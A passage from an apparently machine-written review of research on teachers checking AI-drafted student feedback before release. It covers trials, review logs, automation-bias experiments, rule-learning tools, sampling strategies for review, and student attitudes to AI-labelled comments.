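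According to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*, another trial will evaluate Eedi in 2026–27 in about 236 classes with around 5,900 students. It will test the platform as a whole, so it won't isolate the effect of checking messages. Its length is an advantage, however, because a short trial can miss effects that develop slowly, including any gradual decline in students' own effort. In an earlier two-year trial of Eedi with 3,448 pupils, there was no clear difference after six months, but after a year Eedi pupils were ahead by 0.17 standard deviations.

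### Access without use

Some trials test whether access to a tool benefits students, rather than whether its comments are good. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. The researchers randomly assigned 30 instructors either to add an assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites or to teach as usual. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online activities by 0.90. Across all courses, the reduction in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant.

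This result is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears, because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the assistant affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), which would put an average student almost at the bottom of the class. A few questions to a chatbot are unlikely to have such a large effect.

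The assistant may have had indirect effects, for instance if instructors changed their teaching. The result could also be due to chance. Each group had only 15 instructors, so a few strict graders could make a noticeable difference, and the students didn't all take the same final exam.

The trial also provides little evidence about formative feedback. Liu and colleagues classified the students' requests and found that 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, while only 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutor mode, which guides students toward an answer instead of giving it. The result is a reason for caution about adding a general chatbot to a course, but it doesn't show whether a department should release a model's comments on homework.

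Low use can also hide a benefit. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used Khan Academy's exercises during daily remedial maths sessions. They also had access to its AI tutor, which was set up to coach them without giving answers. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, and students seldom used the tutor. A teacher could have checked every message from the tutor without changing that result. Before paying for review, a school should find out whether students read the comments.

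### Written comments and the missing comparison

Most of these trials concern chats about maths, in which a student can reply to a poor hint. But a comment on an essay usually has to be useful without a follow-up message. Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, tested such comments with 459 upper secondary students learning English. All the students wrote an argumentative essay and then revised it, one group with feedback from GPT-3.5 and the other without feedback.

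Essays in the feedback group improved by 0.19 standard deviations more than those in the comparison group. An average student with feedback would do as well as a student at about the 58th percentile without it. Students with feedback also reported more motivation. But the researchers measured revisions of the same essay, so the result reflects performance with help. To test learning, they would have needed students to write another essay later without comments. They also used automated scoring, which may reward changes that a teacher would consider superficial. And since the comparison group got no feedback, the trial can't show whether a teacher's comments, or a teacher's corrections to the model's comments, would have helped more.

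Involving a person doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which using AI in teaching could undermine learning, and students found the lessons less interesting and enjoyable. But AI can also make human tutors better. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a 783-tutor trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what tutors could say during a chat. Fesler and colleagues conclude that such support can improve students' results, especially when the tutor is less experienced or has low ratings.

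The trials of LearnLM and Tutor CoPilot both add AI to a human tutor. A trial of review before release would have to add a human to the AI:

| Groups compared | What the difference shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and AI without review | Effect of the AI tool | Bastani and colleagues |
| Human alone and human with AI | What AI adds to a tutor | LearnLM trial, Tutor CoPilot |
| AI without review and AI with review | What review adds | None of the trials above |

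The third comparison would need many students if it simply assigned them to reviewed or unreviewed comments. Suppose teachers change a quarter of the draft comments and each change improves a student's later result by 0.2 standard deviations. The other three quarters of students get the same comment either way, so the average difference between the groups is only 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that difference takes about 15.7 / 0.05², or 6,300, students per group.

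In a more efficient design, teachers review all the drafts first, and only the students whose comments a teacher wanted to change are randomised. Half of them get the original comments and half get the edited version. The expected difference is then 0.2 standard deviations, so about 400 students per group are enough, and teachers would have to review around 3,200 drafts to find those 800 students. For ethical reasons, the researchers should remove any harmful or plainly false drafts before randomising. The trial would then measure the value of ordinary edits, such as changes to pacing and tone, which made up most of the tutors' work in the Eedi trial.

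This design can't measure how much delay harms learning, because every student waits for the teacher. To measure this, the researchers would need another group that receives the model's comments immediately. That group might do better on a later unaided test than students who received carefully edited comments a week after moving on to the next topic.

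## Logs and experiments on teachers who review drafts

Review before release protects students only if reviewers notice faulty drafts. None of the tutoring trials compared reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones, so they don't show whether reviewers notice the faults. Logs from teaching platforms show how often teachers change drafts, and experiments with planted errors give some idea of how often the drafts needed changing.

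### 1,349 drafts on a Brazilian platform

On Tutoria, a platform for marking short written answers, the teacher tags an answer, or parts of it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A language model then drafts a comment from the question, the answer and the tag. The teacher can send the draft unchanged, edit it or write a new comment. In a study published in March 2026, Borchers and colleagues analysed 1,349 drafts from earlier controlled studies and ordinary classes, in subjects such as high school chemistry and introductory computer science. The platform used GPT-4 and later DeepSeek-V3, both of which are now old models.

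Teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8%) unchanged. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft. Half the teachers changed fewer than 6% of the drafts they received, while the top tenth changed about two thirds.

The 57 teachers who never edited may still have read every draft. The number of drafts per teacher varied so much (an average of 11.5 with a standard deviation of 39.6) that most teachers probably saw only a few. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts will leave three drafts in a row unchanged 47% of the time (0.778³).

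When teachers did edit drafts, they mostly shortened them, from an average of 48 words to 41, about the length of the drafts they left alone. The edits also simplified the feedback, reducing the share of high-information comments among edited drafts from 60% to 48%. Borchers and colleagues distinguished these comments, which add an explanation or a strategy, from corrective comments, which indicate whether an answer is right or supply the right one.

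When a teacher shortens a draft comment, it may become easier to use, or it may lose the part the student needed. For example, a teacher could cut a draft on the household answer to "Right choice, wrong reason", which is quick to read but gives the student nothing to do. The logs don't measure learning, so they can't show which kind of cut was more common.

Some edits changed the draft's assessment of the student's work or added information the model could not have had. One teacher replaced the draft's congratulations with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another kept the praise but warned the student about possible plagiarism.

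Borchers and colleagues also tested whether software could predict from a draft's text whether a teacher would edit it. They trained classifiers on two thirds of the data and tested them on drafts that other teachers had reviewed. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.75, which means it would pick out the edited draft from a pair of one edited and one unedited draft about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.77, so the true figure could be close to chance.

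Such a classifier could help a school decide which drafts a teacher should read first, but it predicts which drafts teachers will edit rather than which contain errors. It would flag long drafts that are correct and miss the kinds of error that teachers usually overlook. It also had no access to the student's answer, which is needed to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

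Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain errors, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They correct 30 drafts and let 20 faulty ones through. If they also edit 190 sound drafts for length or tone, their approval rate is 78%, about the same as on Tutoria. Very different situations can produce the same rate:

| Situation | Drafts with errors | Errors corrected | Sound drafts edited | Approval rate | Errors that reach students |
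|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 202 | 78% | 2 |
| Some errors, moderately careful reviewers | 50 | 30 | 190 | 78% | 20 |
| Poor drafts, hurried reviewers | 300 | 120 | 100 | 78% | 180 |

Borchers and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as agreement, because teachers may also accept a draft when they lack time or find editing too much trouble. Tutoria's design offers some protection, since teachers have to judge the answer before the model drafts a comment. A teacher who has just tagged the household answer as partially correct is less likely to approve a comment that calls it perfect. But the tag doesn't record why the answer is wrong, so the teacher can still approve a false explanation.

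Approval rates from other systems have the same weakness, including the one from the LearnLM trial, in which tutors sent about three quarters of the drafts unedited. Paper, a tutoring company, reports a lower rate, with reviewers rejecting 420 of 1,402 suggestions (30%). Paper's reviewers may have been stricter than the teachers on Tutoria, or they may have had worse suggestions to review. The rejection count doesn't show how many of the other 982 suggestions contained errors.

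Teaching assistants in a large economics course at the University of Michigan used FeedbackWriter, a tool that judges an essay against each rubric item and suggests comments. The university's *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* reports that the assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's rubric judgements and corrected the other 12%. The corrections are evidence that they did not simply accept everything. To know how many of the 88% were wrong, someone would have to mark the same essays without seeing the AI's judgements.

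The tool was part of a randomised trial with 354 students. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026), students revised their essays better when assistants had the AI's suggestions than when assistants worked alone. The effect was like moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile, or about half a standard deviation. Like the LearnLM trial, this one had no group that received the AI's comments unchecked, so it doesn't show what effect the 12% of corrections had.

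A school can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having a second teacher read the same drafts without seeing the first teacher's edits. Suppose each teacher finds 30 errors, and 18 of these are the same. The second teacher has then found 60% of the first teacher's errors (18 out of 30). If the second teacher also found 60% of all errors, there are about 50 in total (30 / 0.6). Together the teachers found 42, so both missed about eight. That is probably an underestimate, because an error that sounds convincing to one teacher is likely to convince the other as well.

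### Errors planted in marks and ratings

Researchers can plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. Experiments that do this with draft comments for students are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from studies of marks, ratings of teaching videos and judgements about tutors' praise.

Summarizing earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. A teacher who approves the comment "You wrote that the median is higher" on the household answer makes an error of commission. A teacher makes an error of omission by approving a polite remark about spelling without noticing that it ignores the student's mistaken reason.

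*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments in which operators used a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong instructions almost every time. Operators without the aid did better. These experiments are much older than language models and did not involve teaching, but two recent studies planted errors in educational judgements.

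The larger study, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the answer's five parts were correct. In half of the cases, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other half, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, and asked for the teacher's own mark.

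A teacher who accepted the 5 would be three points from the fair mark. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 points if they thought it came from AI. So about half of the error remained, even though the list contained everything teachers needed to correct it. Some may have thought the one wrong part deserved a heavier deduction, but this can't explain the effect of the label, because both groups saw the same work.

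The AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points (22%) after statistical adjustments, but by only 0.20 points (14%) in a simple comparison of averages, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026): "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers' answers fit this explanation, since in the harsh case their views of the system's ability and responsibility statistically explained more than half of the label's effect. If the same holds for comments, reviewers will be slower to remove undeserved criticism than undeserved praise, and a student may rewrite a sound argument because no reviewer questioned the criticism.

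The experiment was an online survey about an invented student, and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Teachers may take more care when a real student will get the mark, or less care when they have already marked dozens of scripts that evening. Every teacher also saw a suggested mark, so the results can't show how much the suggestion changed the marks teachers would have given alone. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a follow-up registered by the same team, in which one group gets no suggestion and another gets an AI mark with an explanation.

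*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a smaller study, directly tested whether people notice wrong AI scores. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first worked alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and stated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these were clear enough to count in the analysis.

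| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Off by two points | 29% |
| Off by three points | 41% |
| Off by four points | 55% |
| Too generous | 51% |
| Too harsh | 40% |
| **All** | 44% |

The conditions were favourable for catching errors, because the raters had already formed their own opinion and had been instructed to verify the AI's scores, not copy them. They still missed 45% of the errors that turned the best possible score into the worst or the reverse, and they objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. The lower figure for harsh errors is in line with the Greek experiment, but it could be due to chance because there were only 26 planted errors.

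Missing an error did less damage here than it would in a feedback system. The raters kept their own scores unless they chose to change them, which they did only about a fifth of the time, so a wrong AI score usually had no effect on the result. When a teacher reviews draft feedback, the draft goes to the student unless the teacher changes it, along with every error the teacher misses.

If reviewers of comments performed like these raters, they would catch 22 of the 50 errors in the example with 1,000 drafts and miss the other 28. They would also reject 95 of the 950 sound drafts. Overall, they would approve 88% of the drafts, and fewer than one in five of the drafts they rejected would contain an error, so a high rejection rate is not proof of careful review either.

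### Experience, explanations and time

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained tutors are less likely than other people to accept an AI's mistakes. The study involved 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. They read tutors' messages praising students and judged whether the praise was effective, meaning that it recognised a specific achievement or effort instead of just saying "good job". In some rounds they also saw GPT-4's answer, sometimes with written reasons. The researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time.

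| Share of wrong decisions | No AI verdict | Verdict only | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, when the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Others, when the AI was wrong | 54% | 76% | 80% |
| Tutors, when the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Others, when the AI was right | 22% | 13% | 12% |

The tutors followed the AI's wrong verdicts less often than the other participants did, but they also overruled its correct ones more often. Across all rounds, the tutors were right 71% of the time and the others 75%. Both groups would have been right 80% of the time if they had always accepted the AI's verdict.

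The first column of the table helps to explain why reviewers find it hard to improve on a model. Even without seeing an AI verdict, the tutors got about half of the cases that GPT-4 failed wrong, which is no better than chance. They made half as many mistakes on the cases it got right. A model's natural errors may therefore occur in cases where people are also unsure, and a test that uses only obvious planted errors will overstate how many real ones reviewers catch.

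Written reasons made people more likely to accept the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Comments on student drafts usually consist of reasons. Even a wrong diagnosis comes with a fluent explanation of what the student supposedly misunderstood, so the results of reviewing such comments may be closer to those in the last column of the table than to those in the middle one.

General teaching experience also can't replace knowledge of the subject. In the *EduPanel* study, one biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. None of the 12 raters objected when they worked alone, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge, but the AI system flagged the mistake. Dong and colleagues therefore see the system as a useful second reader. For the same reason, a department should not ask someone outside the subject to review the drafts.

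According to Monash Business School, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to correct a harsh AI mark. Schools often choose teachers like these to try out new tools.

None of these experiments varied how much time people had. In the study of tutors' praise, tutors took about 6 seconds on average to make a decision, and about 10 when they were shown written reasons. Chen and colleagues ask whether busy teachers working late at night would skip the reasons and just follow the AI, but their experiment could not test this. Hurried reviewers probably catch fewer errors, but there is no figure for how many fewer.

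### Remedies for automation bias

The best-known remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Bulut and colleagues suggest withholding the AI's decision until the end for the same reason. A feedback tool could ask the teacher to type a few words about the student's main problem before it shows the draft. For the household answer, a teacher who has typed "thinks most incomes are high" will more easily notice that the draft is about something else.

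Judging the student's work before seeing the AI's assessment takes time, because the teacher has to read the work carefully. It also isn't sufficient, judging by the *EduPanel* study, in which raters scored every video first but still missed more than half of the planted errors. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores straight away, so it can't show whether raters would have done worse without scoring first.

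Better presentation may help too. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. An essay comment can do this by pointing to the exact sentence it refers to, but not by adding three more sentences of argument.

Lu, Mahesh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays*, used GPT-4o to draft feedback on students' essays. For each rubric item, it picked out the relevant sentences, assessed whether the essay met the requirement and wrote a comment. Five teaching assistants saw all three steps in the margin and talked through their reactions in 20 one-hour sessions. They found GPT-4o's mistakes easy to correct, especially when the tool highlighted the sentences behind a judgement.

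Some of those mistakes followed a pattern. The model confused "demand" with "quantity demanded" when the rubric didn't define them, and it rejected correct statements that were worded differently from the rubric, such as one about a demand curve shifting to the left. An assistant who knows the course will recognise both problems quickly. But the assistants had already graded the same essays themselves, so they came to each draft with a firm opinion. Lu and colleagues also did not count the mistakes the assistants missed, so any judgment that the mistakes were easy to correct applies only to the ones they noticed.

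Megalokonomou and her co-authors are developing a training programme that shows teachers how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. A school could test its effect by planting faulty drafts in the review queue before and after the training. The software would have to withhold these drafts from students even if the teacher approved them. Twenty planted drafts are too few for a reliable figure, since a teacher who catches 12 of them (60%) could have a true rate from about 39% to 78%. With 100 planted drafts and the same 60% caught, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. A department could reach 100 by pooling results from several teachers, but it would learn little about any one of them.

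### Turning one edit into a rule

Teachers who review drafts for a whole class often have to repeat the same correction. In *ValiAssist*, a study from October, Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to learn a correction from the first time a teacher makes it.

The researchers began by watching ten people with teaching experience each spend 12 minutes reviewing draft feedback on short Python programs. Every draft appeared next to the student's code. The researchers divided the recordings into 178 episodes, each covering the review of one draft and lasting about 40 seconds on average.

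| What the reviewer did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Dealt with the draft without interacting with the code | 30% |
| Studied the code first, then decided about the draft | 12% |
| Moved back and forth between the two | 58% |

The 30% may include some careful reviews. Tang and colleagues tracked clicks, text selection, cursor movements and spoken comments, but not where people looked, so a reviewer could have read the code without the study recording it. Some edits, such as deleting a cheerful closing line, also don't depend on the code. But a reviewer who ignored the code could not have known whether the diagnosis was right. Nine of the ten participants had at least one case among the 30%.

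ValiAssist tracks how an instructor revises a draft and proposes a rule with two parts. The "when" part sets conditions on the student's code, the draft or both, such as the draft containing a full solution or exceeding a certain length. The "then" part specifies whether to add, remove, replace or rewrite something. One rule in the study adds an invitation to office hours when a program has severe problems and the draft doesn't mention them.

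A single edit can fit many rules. Suppose a teacher replaces "One huge income raises the sum" with "Which household makes the difference?" in the draft on the household answer. The teacher might replace every explanation with a question, or might do so only when the student's own reason is wrong. These rules differ when the student has already given the right reason, because only the second keeps the explanation, which is a useful confirmation for that student.

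To choose between the possibilities, the system has GPT-4o generate several candidate rules. It applies each one to the original draft and keeps the one whose result comes closest to the teacher's version. The teacher can then inspect the rule, change its conditions and add examples of text that should or shouldn't trigger it. When the teacher applies the rule to the other drafts, the system highlights the passages that triggered it and proposes a revision, which the teacher can accept or reject. It also warns the teacher if a new rule conflicts with an old one.

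Sixteen instructors tried both ValiAssist and a simpler version in which they described their rules in ordinary language. In one task, they had ten minutes to apply their rules to 35 drafts. The drafts they approved with ValiAssist met 91% of the instructors' criteria on average, compared with 57% with the simpler version. In another, they had to repair rules that the researchers had made faulty. The repaired rules gave the right result in 77% of test cases with ValiAssist and 32% with the simpler version.

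One instructor's behaviour shows how automation bias can affect this work. With the simpler version, the instructor wrote five criteria, never looked at them again and kept accepting revisions that violated most of them. With ValiAssist, the same instructor corrected small details by hand and stayed alert to drafts that didn't fit.

ValiAssist improved the result more than the speed of review. Instructors approved about nine drafts in ten minutes with ValiAssist and eight with the simpler version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Any time saved would have to come from reusing the rules in larger classes and on later assignments, which the study didn't test.

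The 91% also measures agreement with the instructors' wishes, and a draft can satisfy all of those and still be wrong. In an earlier round of the study, 12 other participants wrote 83 criteria. More than half required shorter comments or banned complete solutions, and only three required the feedback to name or explain the error. The teachers on Tutoria had similar priorities, judging by their edits. Such rules will make drafts shorter and more restrained, but they won't remove false diagnoses.

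In a technical test, the researchers wrote down the intention behind each of 40 edits and checked in 240 cases whether the rules ValiAssist inferred identified the drafts that needed the same change. The rules identified 69% of those drafts, and 72% of the drafts they selected needed the change. A model that received the written intentions instead of the rules identified 99% of the drafts that needed the change, but only 61% of its selections were correct. Instructors had not refined the inferred rules before the test, so rules in use may do better.

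### Four ways to spread a teacher's time

The example with 1,000 drafts and 50 errors can also be used to compare ways to organise review. Suppose that 30 of the errors share a cause, such as a mistake in a stored solution, and the other 20 are unrelated. A teacher takes a minute per draft and catches 60% of the errors in the drafts they read. No drafts go to students until the review is over.

With full review, the teacher reads for almost 17 hours and lets 20 errors through. A teacher who notices the common cause and corrects the stored solution can remove all 30 related errors, which leaves eight.

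Reviewing a random sample of 100 drafts takes 1.7 hours and gives the teacher an 84% chance of catching at least one of the 30 related errors. If the teacher then corrects the stored solution and has the model rewrite the affected drafts, about 19 errors remain, nearly all of them unrelated to one another. If the teacher doesn't notice the common cause, about 49 remain.

Software can also select which drafts the teacher reads. At the invented rates used earlier for automatic screening, a model judge would flag 80% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the sound ones, giving the teacher 88 drafts to read. The teacher would correct 24 of the 40 faulty drafts among them, so 26 errors would still reach students, 10 in drafts that nobody read and 16 in drafts that the teacher read and approved.

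Rule-based review starts with the same sample of 100 drafts. When the teacher corrects one of the related errors, the system turns the edit into a rule and applies it to the remaining drafts. At the rates in the technical test, the system would find about 21 of the 30 related errors and propose about eight unnecessary changes. That would leave about 28 errors.

| Method | Drafts to read | Teacher's time | Errors that reach students | What it tends to miss |
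|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 16.7 hours | 20, or 8 if the teacher fixes the common cause | Errors that sound convincing |
| Random sample, then fixing the common cause | 100 | 1.7 hours | 19, or 49 if the teacher misses the cause | Isolated errors |
| Flagged drafts only | 88 | 1.5 hours | 26 | Errors that the judge or the teacher finds convincing |
| Random sample, then a rule | About 130 | 2.2 hours | 28 | Isolated errors, and related ones that the rule fails to match |

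The times exclude correcting drafts, rewriting stored solutions and refining rules. In this example, a rule helps less than fixing the source. Rules are more useful when there is no source to fix, for instance when the model keeps giving more help than a particular teacher wants.

The teacher can also combine the methods by reading the sample, fixing the common cause and then reading only the flagged drafts among the rest. The teacher would then read about 160 drafts in less than three hours, and about ten errors would reach students, half as many as when a teacher reviews every draft and corrects each one separately. The advantage depends on how many errors share a cause. If all 50 errors were unrelated, the combination would leave about 25, compared with 20 under full review, but would still take a fraction of the time.

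Under full review, the teacher sees every student's work and may notice a problem that no comment mentions, an advantage these figures leave out. Full review also requires the most attention from the teacher. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites Lisanne Bainbridge's classic 1983 argument that automation often reduces people to passive monitoring, which they do poorly. A teacher who has approved 300 good drafts in a row may not read the next one closely, so the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of errors from the first draft to the thousandth probably overstates how many errors full review catches.

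A teacher who reviews only flagged drafts will never see an error that the judge always misses. In the example, the 912 unflagged drafts contain ten errors. A teacher who reads 100 of those drafts at random has only about an even chance of catching an error.

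## Surveys and interviews with students and teachers

Surveys and interviews can show whether students trust a language model's comments, whether teachers accept the tool and how much work teachers feel it saves. This matters because students may ignore comments they don't trust, and teachers may drop a review routine that takes too long. But these methods are a poor measure of how much students learn, and they can't establish whether the comments are accurate.

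In a trial by Pankiewicz and Baker, summarised in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, programming students got explanations of error messages from GPT-4o, and 81% rated the explanations very or extremely useful. On a later test without the explanations, these students finished faster than the comparison group but did not score higher. Meyer and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 feedback with learners of English and also had them write a second essay on a new topic. Students rated the model's comments as far more useful than the comparison group rated a general instruction to revise (a difference of 1.19 standard deviations), but their second essays were not significantly better (0.13).

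Students can also rate one kind of feedback higher without learning more from it. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students learned about as much from AI feedback as from educators' comments, but found the AI feedback clearer, more specific and more motivating.

### Ratings when the source is unknown

Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback on Feedback*, studied 32 students training as primary school teachers at a German university. The students had written about a short poem and how it changed their view of German grammar, a task with no right or wrong answers. Half got comments from their teacher and half from Llama 3 70B, an older model, which had ten earlier texts with teacher feedback to imitate. The students then described the feedback in their own words without knowing who had written it.

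| What students wrote about the feedback | Teacher's comments (16 students) | Model's comments (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| It was helpful | 13 | 10 |
| It was motivating | 7 | 7 |
| It addressed the content | 6 | 3 |
| It repeated what they had written | 0 | 5 |

Only the difference in repetition was statistically significant. But groups of 16 are too small to show that students found the comments equally helpful. The 95% interval for the difference in helpfulness runs from 14 percentage points in the model's favour to 52 points in the teacher's.

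When the researchers asked who had written the comments, 22 students guessed and 13 were right, about as many as expected by chance. Invented content and exaggerated praise were among the few clues that led to correct guesses.

The researchers also asked all 32 students to assume that a machine had written their feedback. Twenty said this would make it less valuable, and 14 missed the teacher's interest or appreciation. Half of the students had received comments written by their teacher, so these answers reflect attitudes toward AI feedback more than reactions to a particular comment.

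Students recognise a model's comments more easily in some courses than in others. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students in a writing course always identified the source, probably because the instructor's comments were much more personal. In another course, students who were asked to tell a large model's comments from a person's were right only 51% of the time.

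Students' ratings of feedback are linked to who they believe wrote it, even when they are wrong. The trainee teachers in *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) rated model-written comments 7.52 for usefulness on average, but rated comments they believed a model had written only 5.87. They may have marked down anything that looked like AI. They may also have first judged a comment to be weak and then assumed that AI wrote it.

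### Ratings after disclosure

Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, tested how learning the source of feedback affects students' ratings of it, with 472 participants from a range of subjects and academic levels. According to Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026)*, each student got two comments on a piece of their own writing, one from a teacher and one from a model, and rated both before and after learning which was which. Before disclosure, most students thought the better comment was the teacher's. Afterwards, they rated the teacher's comment higher than before and the model's lower, and found the model's comment less authentic and sincere.

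The comments had not changed, so their quality can't explain the shift. The pattern also held across academic levels, genders and fields of study. However, because students rated the same comments twice, they may have inferred that the label ought to matter.

Ruwe and Kuklick (2026), in *Quality counts?*, showed 173 university students feedback labelled as coming from either an educator or a language model. Some of it contained only an evaluation and a definition, and some added worked examples and references to the text. Students trusted the provider less when the label named a model, but they preferred the fuller feedback under both labels, and quality mattered more than the label. The difference in quality was easy to see, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether students would notice a wrong diagnosis that came with a worked example.

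An AI label does not always reduce trust. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which students considered the feedback provider more trustworthy, especially in expertise, when it was labeled as AI.

### The dilemma of labelling

Telling students that a model wrote a comment respects them and lets them decide how far to rely on it, but it may lead them to disregard sound advice. The label doesn't show which comments are faulty. If it made students ignore comments at random, about 93 of every 100 ignored comments would contain no error, given the error rate in Munich.

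There is less evidence that students make less use of feedback labelled as AI-written. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* describes an experiment in which 52 advanced learners of Chinese all received the same AI-written comments on an essay. Half believed that an experienced teacher had written them. Students who saw an AI label rated the comments slightly lower, but not significantly, and made significantly more changes to their texts. The researchers suggest that these students felt less judged. However, more changes don't necessarily make a better essay, and some students may have accepted the AI's suggestions uncritically.

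Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 adults a programming tutorial with comments from Claude Sonnet 4. They told 50 participants that a human teaching assistant had written the comments, and told the others the truth. Participants who believed a teaching assistant had written the comments spent 28% longer on the tasks than those who knew the comments came from AI and had waited equally long for them. This difference did not meet the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set in advance because they were testing several outcomes.

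Of the 50 participants told that their feedback came from a human assistant, 23 didn't believe it. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew they were getting AI feedback, and 26% said they had only skimmed the comments, compared with 7 to 10% in the other groups. Morris and Maes couldn't control who believed the label, so the doubters may have been less committed to the tutorial anyway. Doubters and believers had reported similar experience and attitudes beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

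Hiding the source of feedback is therefore risky even for someone who cares only about results. Morris and Maes point out that instructors could lose students' trust in the same way if they send a model's drafts under their own names. Whether EU law requires instructors to disclose the model's role is a separate question.

A label can also mention both the model and the teacher. In an experiment, 91 undergraduates still found comments produced together by a person and a model genuine after disclosure, but found comments from AI alone less genuine. The nine students interviewed for *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) preferred feedback with human oversight to fully automated feedback, although most could not tell which of their comments involved AI.

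A label crediting both the model and the teacher is misleading unless the teacher did the work it implies. "Reviewed by your teacher" will reassure a student just as much if the teacher approved the draft feedback without reading the essay.

### What teachers want before release

Learny, an assistant from the Norwegian company Learnlab, drafts comments based on the assignment, the curriculum goals and the student's work. Teachers can edit a draft before they send it, and can switch on the note "This feedback was created with assistance from AI". Because the note is optional, a comment without it may still come from a model.

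In *Teacher-GenAI Collaboration to Enhance Formative Feedback*, Kleveland, Giannakos and colleagues (2025) collected written answers from 25 teachers after a presentation of the tool. Two of the four researchers work for Learnlab. Twenty-two teachers had little or no experience with generative AI in their teaching, 14 expected it to save time, and 10 wanted training. Some feared that the model's comments would be worse than their own.

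In early 2025, teachers at a Norwegian secondary school used Learny in their lessons, and 21 of them then gave interviews. Their main condition was that they could check and change each draft. One objected to colleagues who "just click and send", and another would not pass on comments about anything they could not verify. Several rewrote drafts so that students would recognise their teacher and the work they had done in class.

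They also wanted shorter and simpler comments. One complained that the tool wrote long comments on very little work, in language that was hard for students. Another thought the praise could mislead students about how well they had done. Kleveland and colleagues advise teachers to replace difficult words and keep comments short, so that students read to the end.

The tool appealed to many of the teachers because they felt that editing a draft was quicker than starting with an empty page, but nobody measured the difference. Finding time to learn the tool was an obstacle because they already had a full timetable. The school's management had decided to introduce it.

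Learny also lets students request comments that no teacher has reviewed. Teachers liked that students didn't have to wait, but were uneasy about not knowing what advice students had received. One imagined a student with a bad grade protesting that they had followed the feedback. Another pointed out that a student could request feedback five times and get five different comments on unchanged work. A third suggested a limit of two or three requests.

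The teachers were volunteers at one school, and the company helped run the workshops. They wanted to check every draft, but they might not keep doing so, since in logs from other platforms, teachers sent most drafts unchanged.

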